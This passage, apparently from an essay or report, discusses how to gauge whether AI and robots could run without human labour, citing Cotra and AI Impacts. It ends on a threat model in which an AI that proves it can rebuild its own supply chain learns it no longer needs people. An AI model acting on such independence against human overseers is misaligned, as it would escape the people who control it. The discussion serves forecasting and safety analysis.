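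The number of robots sold could lead people to overestimate or underestimate how close AI is to doing without human labour. A few thousand robots that could repair one another and the power station might make AI much more independent than a million that human mechanics repair every week. It would therefore be useful to record how long robots work between breakdowns, what share of their parts come from factories without human workers, and how often a person has to intervene.

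Even with this information, Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work, a few people would still do odd jobs, and it would be hard to tell how replaceable those people were. The obvious test would be to send everyone home and see what stopped, but AI Impacts considers it dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it can rebuild its own supply chain, because the AI would learn from a successful test that it no longer needed anyone.
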